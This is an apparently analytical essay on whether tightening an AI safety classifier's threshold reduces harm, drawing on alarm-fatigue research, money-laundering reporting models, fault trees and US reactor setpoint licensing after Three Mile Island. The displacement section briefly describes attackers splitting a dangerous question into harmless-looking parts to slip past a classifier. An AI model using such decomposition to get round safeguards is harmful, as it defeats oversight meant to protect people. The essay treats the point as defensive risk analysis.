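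Reviewers may not stay that reliable. At the loose threshold, a harmful request is 80 times as likely to produce a flag as a harmless one (80% against 1%). At the tight threshold, it is 19 times as likely (95% against 5%). A flag is therefore weaker evidence of harm, and a careful reviewer should want about four times as much evidence from the request itself before acting. The absence of a flag becomes more reassuring, so the reviewer also has more reason to ignore unflagged requests. Wickens and Colcombe use Meyer's terms "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for trusting the absence of one. Tightening tends to lower compliance and raise reliance.

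Discounting flags in this way can be reasonable, but it harms the stack if compliance falls too far. The tight threshold flags 95 harmful requests instead of 80, so reviewers catch fewer if the fraction they recognise drops from 90% to below 76%. If that fraction fell in proportion to the harmful share of flags, from 1 in 126 to 1 in 527, they would catch about 20 requests instead of 72. The result for overloaded reviewers happens to be the same, but hiring more people would not fix the discounting.

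How people respond to more false alarms has to be tested, and the effect is not always harmful. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved student pilots' accuracy.

Planted harmful requests can test for this effect too, if each reviewer gets the same number of flags at both thresholds. Otherwise, the effects of overload could be mistaken for those of distrust. The test also has to last long enough for reviewers to learn how often the flags are wrong.

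### Banks that report too much

Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006; published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011) uses an economic model of money-laundering control to explain why an organisation might choose a threshold that is too tight. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction, which may be legal or laundering, and receives a signal that is right more often than wrong. The bank can report the transaction to the government or stay silent, but it cannot pass on the signal itself. If the government successfully prosecutes a laundering case that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it does not fine the bank for reporting a legal transaction.

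The government chooses how hard to investigate. An effort *I* is the probability that it discovers the truth, and costs *kI*². A prosecution prevents harm worth ρ*h*, where ρ is the recoverable share of the damage. If the government thinks the transaction is laundering with probability *q*, its best effort is

*I* = *q*ρ*h*/2*k*.

The government's effort is therefore proportional to how suspicious the transaction looks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, and that ρ*h*/2*k* equals 1. If the bank reports only transactions with a high signal, it files 180 reports and half of them are correct. The government investigates each with effort 0.5 and prosecutes 45 cases. If the bank tightens its threshold until it reports all 1,000 transactions, each report has a 10% chance of being correct. The government then investigates each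 with effort 0.1 and prosecutes 10 cases, the same number as if it had received no reports.

Prosecutions fall even though the investigators have no fixed limit on their capacity. They make less effort because they can no longer tell from a report which transactions deserve it.

High fines push the bank to this extreme. In the example, a transaction with a low signal has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 1.2% chance of discovering the truth about an unreported transaction. Once the fine exceeds about 6,700 times the cost of a report, reporting such a transaction is cheaper than risking the fine. If the fine is too low, the bank does not monitor. Prosecutions therefore rise with fines at first and later fall back to their original level, which Takáts calls the "Information Laffer curve". The paper recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report, because every additional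 report makes the others less informative.

Takáts compares the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions rose by an average of about 20,400 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 44,500 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Treasury agency that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

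The data fit the model but do not test it well. They include no comparison group of banks whose fines stayed the same, and prosecutors might have brought fewer cases for other reasons. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and assumes that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to verify for a hidden activity. The model covers one bank and one transaction, and treats a report as only a yes or no. Actual reports run to three pages and contain details that investigators could use to rank them.

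Evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This research design is stronger than a comparison of national trends. However, the paper studies inspections rather than fines, and an inspection might teach a bank what to look for as well as frighten it.

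The model is relevant to an AI developer if the people who set a classifier's threshold are blamed for misses but not for wasted reviews, and if reviewers see only that a request was flagged. One test is to show some reviewers the classifier's score and the passage that triggered the flag. If they catch many more planted requests at the tight threshold than reviewers who see only the flag, the flag alone leaves out useful information.

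### A fallback that fails more often

Stopping a request at the main model may just send it to another one. Consider only the newly stopped cases, since tightening does not change the route of the others. Let *p*_M be the probability that the main model, with the safeguards behind it, fails on such a case, and let *h*_M be the average harm when it does. Let *p*_F and *h*_F be the same quantities for the fallback model. Tightening raises expected harm if

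*p*_F*h*_F > *p*_M*h*_M.

Suppose the fallback fails on 3% of the newly stopped cases, and the main model would have failed on 1% of them. For every 1,000 cases that the tighter threshold moves to the fallback, failures rise from 10 to 30. If every failure is equally harmful, expected harm from these cases triples. If a fallback failure does only a quarter as much harm as a main-model failure, the 30 fallback failures do as much harm as 7.5 main-model failures, and expected harm falls by 25%. Expected harm stays the same if a fallback failure does a third as much harm as a main-model failure.

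Whether a less capable fallback reduces harm depends on the request. When someone wants help with a weapon, a weaker model may be easier to trick, but it also gives less useful instructions, so *h*_F may be much smaller than *h*_M. When someone asks about a dangerous drug interaction, a weaker model may make more mistakes, and a wrong answer does the same damage whichever model gave it. A classifier that covers almost all of biology stops both kinds of request. A developer therefore has to add up the changes in harm across both kinds, because the fallback may reduce harm from attackers without reducing harm to patients.

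Overall failure rates are a poor guide. The main model might fail on 1% of all its traffic but on 5% of the requests just below the old threshold, in which case sending those to a fallback that fails on 3% of them would help. Before changing the threshold for any user, a developer can run the same sample of requests that the tighter threshold would newly stop through both complete routes and grade how often and how badly each fails. By the usual formula, distinguishing a 3% failure rate from a 1% rate takes roughly 800 requests on each route.

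### When a correct action contributes to an accident

Reliability engineers describe this kind of system with a non-coherent fault tree, in which a part's correct operation can help cause an accident. In *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews give the example of two cars, one behind the other, approaching a red light while a third crosses on green. If the first car runs the light, it hits the third. If the first car stops as it should and the second does not, the second hits it from behind.

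*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) analyses a gas pipe that has the same structure as a model with a fallback. When a detector finds a leak, it closes a valve upstream. If the valve sticks open, gas escapes and explodes if something ignites it. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it and a relief valve should vent the gas. If the relief valve fails, the pipe bursts next to a permanent source of ignition. The explosion therefore has two possible sets of causes:

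- a leak, a stuck valve and an ignition source beyond the valve;
- a leak, a valve that closes correctly and a failed relief valve.

Let *v* be the probability that the valve sticks, *i* the probability of ignition beyond it and *r* the probability that the relief valve fails. If these are independent, the probability of an explosion after a leak is

*vi* + (1 − *v*)*r*.

A more reliable valve raises this probability whenever *r* is greater than *i*. The paper sets all three to 5%, so an explosion follows 5% of leaks whether or not the valve closes, and the valve's reliability makes no difference. If *r* is 3% and *i* is 1%, as in the fallback example, reducing the chance of a stuck valve from 5% to 1% raises the explosion risk per leak from 2.90% to 2.98%.

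A common simplification would hide this. Because parts usually work, analysts often delete the working part from the second set of causes and keep only the leak and the failed relief valve. In the paper's example, this slightly overestimates the total risk. It also makes the tree coherent, and in a coherent tree a better valve can never increase the risk. With the unequal rates, the simplified formula gives a fall in risk from 3.05% to 3.01% when the risk actually rises, so an assumption that is conservative about the size of a risk can still give the wrong answer about whether a change makes things safer.

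Sharvia and Papadopoulos, in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis*, call the use of non-coherent trees controversial and note that the standard *Fault Tree Handbook* leaves out NOT gates, which represent a part that has not failed. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* raises the objection that if a part's success contributes to an accident, the real problem may be the design. That is a good reason to fix the relief valve or the fallback model. Until someone does, an analysis that leaves out the valve's correct action cannot show the danger of making the valve more reliable.

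A NOT gate in the diagram does not prove that tightening is harmful, because analysts sometimes use one only to exclude situations in which a failure would not matter, such as a speed monitor breaking on a turbine that is not running. The developer still has to measure the failure rates on both routes, including the failure rate of whatever receives the case after the safeguard works as intended.

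### Displacement to other routes

People whose requests a system stops can also leave it. Suppose the safeguards behind the classifier would have missed a fraction *q* of the newly stopped harmful requests, each doing harm *h*. After the threshold tightens, a fraction *s* of the people who made those requests try another route, where they succeed with probability *u* and do harm *h*′. Ignoring other effects, tightening lowers expected harm only if

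*qh* > *suh*′.

If the later safeguards in the invented stack would have stopped 12 of the 15 newly stopped requests, tightening prevents 3 harmful answers a day. Total harm then rises if 4 of the 15 people move to an unprotected model that gives them equally harmful help. Displacement adds the most harm when the stack is strong, because people who leave escape safeguards that would have stopped them. They also make their later requests elsewhere, including some that the loose threshold would have caught.

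A tighter threshold can also hurt harmless users. If a small fraction of the 39,996 additional false alarms leads people to switch to a less protected tool, they face that tool's mistakes, and their employers may lose the monitoring that came with the original system. None of this harm appears in the original developer's records, which show only fewer requests.

Money laundering shows displacement both within a system and between systems. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split large deposits into smaller ones, which is known as smurfing. Takáts explains that this weakness led the authorities to introduce reports based on suspicion in 1996. They deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not rely on a simple rule. An attacker who breaks a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts uses much the same method, and lowering a classifier's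 threshold for each part may only lead the attacker to use smaller parts.

The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research co-written by the economist Alessandro Peri on how international rules meant to reduce money laundering in one part of the world can displace it to another.

A restriction can still work even if some people move elsewhere. Takáts notes that the cash-reporting rule makes laundering more cumbersome even though launderers can avoid it. An attacker may likewise give up or find only a less capable model. In the formula, these outcomes appear as a lower *s*, *u* or *h*′.

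A developer could estimate *s* by applying the tight threshold to a random sample of accounts and counting how many people retry, switch to another of its products or stop using the service. For people who go elsewhere, it cannot estimate *u* or *h*′ from its own records. It would need to test the alternatives people are likely to use, or get information from the companies that run them.

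## How reactor licensing argues for a margin

Reactor licensing starts with whether a safeguard acts early enough to prevent one particular kind of damage, which is a narrower question than overall safety. Under a US rule that dates from 1968, applicants for a reactor licence must propose thresholds for the plant's automatic protection and justify them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the proposal.

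### From safety limit to setpoint

*Technical specifications* (section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) defines a safety limit as a bound on a variable, such as pressure, that protects the barriers holding in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart it until the NRC agrees. Automatic protection must therefore correct an abnormal situation before the variable exceeds the limit. In an NRC example, a safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (psi), which becomes the limit in the plant's licence.

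A pressure trip must act before the pressure reaches the safety limit of 1,325 psi, because the control rods take time to enter the core and the pressure may keep rising in the meantime. Engineers therefore calculate a lower value, called the analytical limit. Their safety analysis shows that if protection starts by the time the pressure reaches this value, the pressure will stay below the safety limit. The setpoint, the reading at which the trip should act, has to be lower still because instruments are imprecise.

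The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard for calculating this last step. For each source of random error, engineers must be 95% confident that their allowance covers at least 95% of the errors. They combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of the squares, because they are unlikely to all be large at once. They add systematic errors directly.

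Consider an invented pressure trip with an analytical limit of 1,100 psi and a sensor that covers a range of 1,500 psi. The manufacturer's allowance for drift is 0.25% of that range every six months, and technicians recalibrate the sensor every 24 months. Drift can therefore reach 1% of the range, or 15 psi. Suppose that heat during an accident adds a random error of up to 10 psi and the test equipment one of up to 6 psi. The combined random error is

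√(15² + 10² + 6²) = 19 psi.

A systematic error of 5 psi in the unsafe direction brings the total to 24 psi, so the setpoint can be no higher than 1,076 psi. The operator might choose 1,070 psi to leave a little extra room.

| Quantity | Pressure (psi) |
|---|---:|
| Safety limit | 1,325 |
| Analytical limit | 1,100 |
| Highest acceptable setpoint | 1,076 |
| Chosen setpoint | 1,070 |
| Highest pressure expected in normal operation | 1,050 |

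The result depends on judgements about the errors. If the sensor's drift in each six-month period were independent of its drift in the others, the total drift would be only 7.5 psi and the setpoint could be as high as 1,081 psi. An earlier draft of the guide, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), required engineers to add the drifts instead. The draft also estimates that, with the full allowance, measurement error has at most a 2.5% chance of delaying the trip past the analytical limit, because half of the 5% of errors outside the allowance make the trip act early. Broken equipment and software faults add to this risk.

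The invented plant has only 20 psi between its highest normal pressure and its trip setpoint, so a larger allowance, which lowers the setpoint, would cause more unnecessary trips. For a plant in this position, the draft recommends buying more accurate instruments or calibrating them more often, rather than cutting the allowance. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent is improving the detector instead of moving its threshold.

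An AI developer can measure a classifier's errors, but it has nothing like an analytical limit to set the threshold against, because no model predicts the score at which a conversation starts to do damage.

### Five levels of defence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides a reactor's defence in depth into five levels:

1. preventing abnormal operation and failures through sound design, construction and maintenance;
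2. detecting and controlling abnormal operation before it becomes an accident;
3. controlling the accidents that engineers designed the plant to withstand, for example with emergency cooling;
4. controlling severe accidents, in which the core may melt, and limiting what escapes;
5. reducing the harm to people from a release, for example by evacuating them.

The IAEA asks designers to keep the levels as independent as practicable. They still affect each other, because an unnecessary trip ends the normal operation that the first level is meant to preserve.

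### How a design-basis analysis proves a margin

Most licensing calculations concern the third level. Engineers choose an accident, called a design-basis accident, make conservative assumptions about it, and show that the plant stays within an acceptance limit.

The rule on emergency core cooling is a good example. A reactor's uranium fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, which overheat if the cooling water escapes. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (section 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires operators to analyse enough breaks in the cooling pipes to include the most severe one, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water escaping from both ends.

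The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F. Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the reaction between cladding and steam must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen it theoretically could. The core must also stay in a shape that lets water cool it, and the cooling must last as long as necessary.

Appendix K to the regulations requires conservative assumptions for this calculation. The traditional form assumes that the reactor has been running at 2% above its licensed power, that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 standard predicts, and that the emergency cooling system suffers its most damaging single equipment failure. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, an analysis on file in 2007 gave a peak temperature of 2,110 °F for the worst break, 90 degrees below the limit.

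If *T* is the calculated peak temperature, the argument is that

*T*(real conditions) ≤ *T*(assumed conditions) ≤ 2,200 °F.

The calculation establishes the second inequality. The first requires that each assumption is at least as bad as reality and that a worse value never lowers the temperature. The latter requirement resembles the condition for a coherent system. The model that calculates *T* must also be accurate or err towards high temperatures.

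A successful analysis therefore supports a claim only about the accidents on its list. It does not establish how often those accidents happen, what happens if two pieces of equipment fail when the analyst assumed only one would, or whether the settings that protect against a broken pipe make some other accident more likely.

### When the cautious direction reverses

An assumption can be cautious for one failure and optimistic for another, even within the same accident. The standard example is the pressure in the containment, the strong building around the reactor. This pressure rises when a pipe breaks and the escaping water turns to steam.

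An engineer should assume a high pressure when checking whether the building will hold, but a low one when checking whether emergency water will refill the core. As the water rises around the hot fuel, some of it boils, and the steam has to escape through the pipes and out of the break. At a lower pressure, the same mass of steam takes up more space and is harder to push through the pipes, so it backs up above the core and slows the rising water.

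Steam at 2 atmospheres is about half as dense as steam at 4. If the water waiting outside the core pushes equally hard in both cases, and friction in the pipes grows with the square of the steam's speed, roughly 28% less steam escapes per second at the lower pressure. Appendix K therefore requires the reflooding calculation to assume a containment pressure that errs on the low side, with every pressure-reducing system operating, which is the opposite of what the other check needs.

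| Assumption | Will the building hold? | Will the core refill? |
|---|---|---|
| Sprays and fans that cool the building | Some fail | All work |
| Spray water | Warm | Cold |
| Open space in the building | Small | Large |
| Heat absorbed by concrete and steel | Little | Much |

No single pressure is cautious for both purposes, and the same conflict affects thresholds. If the operator lowers the pressure at which the sprays start, this adds some margin for the building but reduces it for the core. An analysis of the building alone would show only the added margin.

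Whether a larger or smaller estimate of instrument error is conservative also depends on its use. At each calibration, technicians check how far a setpoint has moved since the last one, and a large movement suggests a faulty sensor. According to the industry standard quoted in the 2021 guide, engineers should use the larger estimate of error to be conservative when choosing a setpoint, but the smaller one when deciding how much movement to allow before a sensor fails its test, because a wide tolerance can hide a fault.

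Suppose the engineer in the earlier example doubles the drift allowance to 30 psi to be safe. The highest acceptable setpoint falls from 1,076 to about 1,063 psi, which gives more protection against high pressure. But if the test tolerance combines drift with the error of the test equipment, it widens from 16 to 31 psi, and a faulty sensor whose reading had shifted by 25 psi would now pass the test.

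Making the tolerance too narrow is also a mistake. The NRC draft aims for a width at which 5% of healthy sensors fail the test. It warns that a method with many more false detections could "compromise the credibility of the assessment" or cause unnecessary actuations that harm the plant's overall safety.

An AI developer could make a similar error by overestimating the base rate of harmful requests, which seems cautious but makes the reviewers' job look easier than it is. If the developer of the invented stack assumes 1,000 harmful requests a day instead of 100, it will expect 1 in 54 flags at the tight threshold to be correct, when the true figure is 1 in 527.

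### Best estimates with stated uncertainty

By the late 1980s, research had shown that Appendix K greatly overestimates temperatures. The NRC's final rule in the Federal Register (1988) therefore let operators instead calculate what would realistically happen, compare their model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show with high probability that the core stays within the limits. The NRC considers the 95th percentile of the estimated results sufficient for this. The rule still offered both methods in July 2026.

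Suppose a realistic calculation gives a most likely peak of 1,500 °F, with 95% of the plausible results below 1,800 °F, while Appendix K gives 2,100 °F for the same plant. The plant meets the 2,200 °F limit either way. The realistic calculation separates 300 degrees of known uncertainty from 400 degrees of spare margin, whereas the Appendix K figure combines the likely temperature with an unknown amount of overestimation.

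The NRC also changed its rules so that operators must report errors in their models within 30 days if the absolute sizes of the resulting temperature changes add up to more than 50 °F. One commenter wanted errors in opposite directions to cancel, so that changes of +60 °F and −55 °F would count as 5 °F. The NRC counts them as 115 °F because it regards a large error in either direction as a reason to doubt the whole model.

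The NRC explained how the 1988 rule would affect safety. A lower calculated temperature lets an operator run parts of the core at higher power, which reduces the margin to 2,200 °F. If the operator raises total power by 5%, slightly less than 5% more radioactive material could escape in a meltdown. But letting some fuel run hotter also gives designers more freedom to reduce the number of neutrons that hit the wall of the reactor vessel.

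Neutrons make the vessel's steel brittle, so a crack can spread if cold water reaches the hot wall while the vessel is under pressure. This danger is called pressurised thermal shock. The strict cooling analysis therefore restricted a way of protecting the vessel. The NRC concluded that the rule could both help and harm safety, and that the net effect would differ from plant to plant.

This shows that a regulator recognised the mechanism, but it is weak evidence that Appendix K made any particular plant less safe. The NRC gave no figure for the reduction in thermal shock, and it expected little change in public risk because large pipe breaks are so unlikely. Operators also had a financial reason to support the rule. The NRC estimated that a 5% power increase would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant, and most of the supportive comments came from the industry.

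### Adding up the accidents

A realistic calculation still deals with one accident at a time. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the sequences of events that could damage the core and adds up their frequencies. If accident *i* begins *fᵢ* times a year and leads to core damage with probability *pᵢ*, the total frequency of core damage is

*F* = Σ *fᵢpᵢ*.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) used a sum of this kind in its work on safety margins in the 2000s. The agency treated a loss of margin as a higher probability that a load, such as temperature, exceeds what a barrier can withstand, and added this up over the sequences of events in a plant's risk model. The sum gives a single net result for a change that improves the margin in one sequence and reduces it in another.

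In an invented example, a stricter cooling requirement makes core damage a tenth as likely after a large pipe break but twice as likely after sudden overcooling of the vessel.

| Accident | Frequency per year | Chance of core damage before | Chance of core damage after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large pipe break | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Sudden overcooling | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

A design-basis analysis of the pipe break would show a large improvement. But the total frequency of core damage rises from 20 to 21 in 100 million per year, because overcooling happens a hundred times as often as the pipe break.

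PRA can also count the benefit of safeguards that a licensing analysis ignores. Anticipatory trips shut a reactor down at the start of a disturbance, before the main trips would act. By definition, the licensing analysis takes no credit for them. An NRC regional office found that operators often did little or no maintenance on these trips at older plants that had no formal requirements for them. The NRC's *Technical Specifications for Anticipatory Trips* estimates what such requirements would achieve.

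One of these trips acts when the turbine stops. Without it, the pressure may rise until a relief valve opens, and the valve may then stick open and let coolant escape, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 before operators of similar plants changed their pressure setpoints. The NRC assumed that formal requirements would cut the trip's failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. It multiplied the following figures:

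- 2.12 events a year in which the turbine stops;
- a 0.0099 reduction in the probability that the trip fails;
- a 50% chance that the valve opens if the trip fails;
- a 1% chance that the valve sticks open;
- a 10% chance that the operators do not close a backup valve.

The result is about one leak fewer per 100,000 reactor-years, and one core melt fewer per 3.8 million.

These figures are only as reliable as their inputs. The 1 in 100 came from judgement and conversations with a senior inspector, and the NRC assumed the 10% for operator error. If operators failed half the time, the benefit would be five times as large. The calculation also leaves out unnecessary shutdowns caused by the trip. A PRA can reveal harm elsewhere in the plant only if someone has included it in the model.

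The NRC requires more than an acceptable total risk. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, covers operators who use PRA to support a change to their licence. The change must preserve defence in depth, maintain sufficient safety margins, keep any increase in risk small and come with a plan to monitor its effects. It must also comply with the regulations unless the operator is seeking an exemption. An increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The increase in the invented example is one in 100 million, so it would easily pass this numerical test.

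The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) proposed a voluntary version of the cooling rule along these lines. The NRC's *Conceptual Outline for Risk-Informed 10 CFR 50.46* lists defence in depth, safety margins and numerical criteria as separate parts of the assessment.

### Uneven caution

Conservative estimates can also distort choices between risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser make this argument about American regulation of possible carcinogens in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). Analysts often estimate such a risk by choosing a high value for each of several uncertain factors and multiplying them together. If they set five independent factors at twice their expected values, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk, though each doubling may look reasonable by itself.

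Nichols and Zeckhauser's main concern is that the exaggeration varies from one risk to another. If every estimate were 32 times too high, regulators could still rank the risks correctly. But suppose a regulator can afford to control either a dust that kills 10 people a year or a solvent that kills 2. Its assumptions double the estimate for the dust to 20 deaths and multiply the estimate for the solvent by 32, to 64. The regulator therefore controls the solvent and prevents 2 deaths a year instead of 10.

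Nichols and Zeckhauser report a real case in which early figures may have misled a regulator. In the late 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency gave high priority to benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant, based on emission estimates about five times as high as its final ones. They call it an open question whether conservatism increases total risk. Some risk assessors disagree that estimates are too cautious. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, a senior official at the US workplace-safety agency disputes the view in Congress that they are too cautious.

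The NRC made a similar argument about reactors in the Federal Register, writing that maintaining unnecessary margin can use up resources that would do more for safety elsewhere. An AI developer would face the same problem if it used high estimates for every step towards a biological weapon but best guesses for the harm done when a classifier delays a security repair. Comparing the two totals would then favour a tighter threshold even if tightening raised expected harm.

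### Errors that nobody has found

Conservatism is useful because it can protect against mistakes in the analysis itself. Appendix K originally allowed engineers to use the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how quickly hot cladding passes heat to the water and steam around it, and several approved models used it. Later research showed that the formula overestimates this heat transfer in some conditions, so the cladding could get hotter than the calculation predicted.

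In 1988, the NRC let operators keep these models because their other assumptions more than made up for the error. But if later changes to a model lowered its calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more, the operator could no longer use the formula where it was unsafe. An operator who had removed the excess conservatism before anyone discovered the error might have lost the margin that was covering it. A best estimate allows only for the uncertainty that analysts know about.

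Spare margin protects less when the limit itself is wrong. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because research had found further ways for fuel cladding to become brittle in loss-of-coolant accidents. A plant far below the old limits might still have been safe, but one just below them had less margin than its calculations showed.

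Some failures may not depend much on the peak temperature. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026) describes the temperature and oxidation limits as stand-ins for the real aim of keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. The American industry now wants to leave fuel in reactors longer, and fuel used that long can break into fragments during an accident. The fragments can move inside the cladding and spill out if it bursts. Cladding can burst well below the 2,200 °F limit, so a core could stay hundreds of degrees under it and still lose fuel.

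## The operating record of reactors

Seven American reactors provide the best-documented case of a stricter threshold in operation. Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) built them to the same basic design as the reactor at Three Mile Island. After the accident there in March 1979, the NRC made their owners change the settings that protect against high pressure. Six years later the owners asked to move one of those settings back and published data on the stricter settings' effects.

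### The changes after Three Mile Island

Relief valves at these plants release steam when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system gets too high. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was set to open at 2,255 psi, below the 2,355 psi at which the reactor tripped. Valves with this setting opened in many ordinary disturbances. In a letter to the NRC, Mattimoe (1979), chief engineer of the utility that ran the Rancho Seco plant in California, cited a B&W count of about 146 openings before the accident. Including the accident, valves at these plants had stuck open seven times, three of them while the reactor was producing power.

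The NRC required three changes, and in 1985 the owners proposed to reverse one of them fully and another in part.

| Setting | Before the accident | After the accident | Owners' proposal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relief valve opens | 2,255 psi | 2,450 psi | 2,450 psi |
| Reactor trips on high pressure | 2,355 psi | 2,300 psi | 2,355 psi |
| Reactor trips if the turbine stops | No such trip | At 20% power or more | At 45% power or more |

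Only the change from 2,355 to 2,300 psi strictly tightens a threshold. Raising the relief valve's setpoint makes a different safeguard act later, and the turbine trip is a new safeguard, an anticipatory trip.

Together, the changes meant that the reactor now tripped before the relief valve opened, rather than after. Mattimoe reviewed the past openings and judged that almost none would have happened at the new settings, even without the anticipatory trip.

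The new settings also caused more shutdowns. B&W had designed these plants to keep running through many disturbances by using a runback, a rapid automatic reduction in power. One station had 47 successful runbacks in five and a half years before 1979, including 14 after it lost one of its two main feedwater pumps at full power. The relief valve had helped by releasing pressure. With the new settings, losing a feedwater pump nearly always tripped the reactor.

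Two turbine failures at or near full power at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1979 show the exchange. Both times, the reactor tripped and the relief valve stayed shut. Mattimoe judged that at the old settings the valve would have opened and high pressure would not have tripped the reactor.

*Justification for Raising Setpoint for Reactor Trip on High Pressure* (B&W Owners Group, 1985) compared trip rates before 1979 with those from 1980 to 1984. The average rate of trips on high pressure did not change. But anticipatory trips were now shutting reactors down in disturbances that would otherwise have reached the pressure setpoint a few seconds later. The combined rate of both kinds of trip had doubled.

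There was no comparison group of plants that kept the old settings, so other causes may have contributed. But the plants that had been best at runbacks showed the largest increases, which supports the owners' explanation.

### What the lower trip setpoint contributed

To justify returning the trip setpoint to 2,355 psi, the owners had to show that the relief valve would still rarely open. The valve is set at 2,450 psi, so it opens only if the rise in pressure after a trip (the overshoot) and the instrument errors together reach 95 psi, the difference between the two setpoints.

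The owners had good data on 47 high-pressure trips. The overshoot was at most 10 psi in 33 of them, and the largest was 51 psi. A computer model of a turbine failure predicted that the overshoot would shrink from 50 to 30 psi at the higher setpoint, because safety valves on the steam lines would be close to opening and would soon carry heat away. The owners did not rely on this predicted reduction and used the overshoots measured at 2,300 psi.

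They then simulated high-pressure trips, each with a random overshoot and random instrument errors. At 2,355 psi, one simulated trip in 100,000 opened the valve. The count rose to 55 at 2,365 psi and 1,485 at 2,375 psi. Giving up 55 psi of margin therefore added almost no valve openings, but giving up another 20 psi would have made them about 1,500 times as frequent.

A single opening is too few for a precise estimate. By the usual formula for rare events, the model's true rate could be nearly six in 100,000, but even that would make little practical difference. The plants had 65 high-pressure trips in 35 reactor-years, or 1.86 a year each, so the owners expected

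1.86 × 1/100,000 = 1.86 openings per 100,000 reactor-years.

Relief valve openings from all other causes were estimated at 0.0806 per reactor-year, or 8,060 per 100,000 reactor-years. In most of these, operators opened the valve while following their emergency guidelines, and the trip setpoint has no effect on such openings. Instrument faults were another cause. At Crystal River in Florida in February 1980, after the settings had changed, a fault in an instrument power supply led to the relief valve opening. According to an NRC task force, about 40,000 gallons of coolant ended up in the containment building.

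After the relief valve's setpoint rose to 2,450 psi, lowering the trip setpoint to 2,300 psi added almost no protection against a stuck valve. The anticipatory trip may also have been unnecessary for this purpose, since the owners calculated that the plants would meet the NRC's limits on valve openings without it.

All this depends on the overshoot data. An earlier analysis had estimated 22 openings per 100,000 high-pressure trips with the trip set at 2,300 psi, which is 150 psi below the pressure at which the valve opens. The new estimate was 22 times lower, although the gap was smaller. The earlier analysts used disturbances in which the valve had opened, so they had to estimate how high the pressure would have gone if it had stayed shut. The new data did not need that correction, but changing the data altered the estimate far more than changing the setpoint did.

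The harm from the lower setpoint is harder to isolate. The owners judged that operators could probably have prevented 12 of the 47 trips with another 55 psi of margin. In a slow disturbance, that margin gives them an extra 30 to 60 seconds to act, for example by switching away from a faulty sensor or taking manual control. The owners counted another 12 trips that followed turbine failures at 40% power or less. Preventing those would have required both the higher pressure setpoint and a higher power level for the anticipatory trip.

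Without these 24 trips, the average would have been 4.6 per plant per year instead of 5.3. The pressure setpoint alone accounts for 12 of them, or about 0.3 a year. The total of 24 is an upper estimate, because it assumes that every operator intervention and every runback would have worked. Six of the 12 turbine failures also began below 20% power, where the anticipatory trip should not have been active, so it is unclear how raising its threshold would have helped.

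Much of the increase in the trip rate must have come from the other two changes, so the doubling does not measure the effect of the lower setpoint alone. The owners expected only part of the old runback ability to return while the relief valve stayed at 2,450 psi.

### The safety argument and the NRC's answer

The owners argued that fewer trips would make the plants safer, because each trip puts demands on safety equipment and wears components. They did not calculate how many accidents this would prevent. They also had a commercial reason to want fewer shutdowns, and openly listed plant availability alongside safety as an aim.

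The NRC put the chance that an open relief valve fails to close at 2%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, restoring the setpoint would cause about 0.037 additional stuck valves (1.86 × 0.02) per 100,000 reactor-years. It would also avoid about 34,000 trips over the same period if the owners were right about the 12. The higher setpoint is then safer as long as each avoided trip had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an accident as serious as a stuck valve. One in a million seems easy to exceed, but nobody in the exchange estimated the actual chance.

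The NRC accepted both changes in April 1986. *Acceptance of Babcock & Wilcox Topical Reports BAW-1890 and BAW-1893* (Pastis, 1986) forwarded the agency's evaluations to the utility that ran the Oconee plant. In them, the NRC agreed that the changes made after Three Mile Island had increased the frequency of trips and that each trip challenges safety systems. It called this an undesired side effect. It also concluded that those earlier changes had worked as intended, since none of the pressures in the owners' data reached the relief valve's setpoint.

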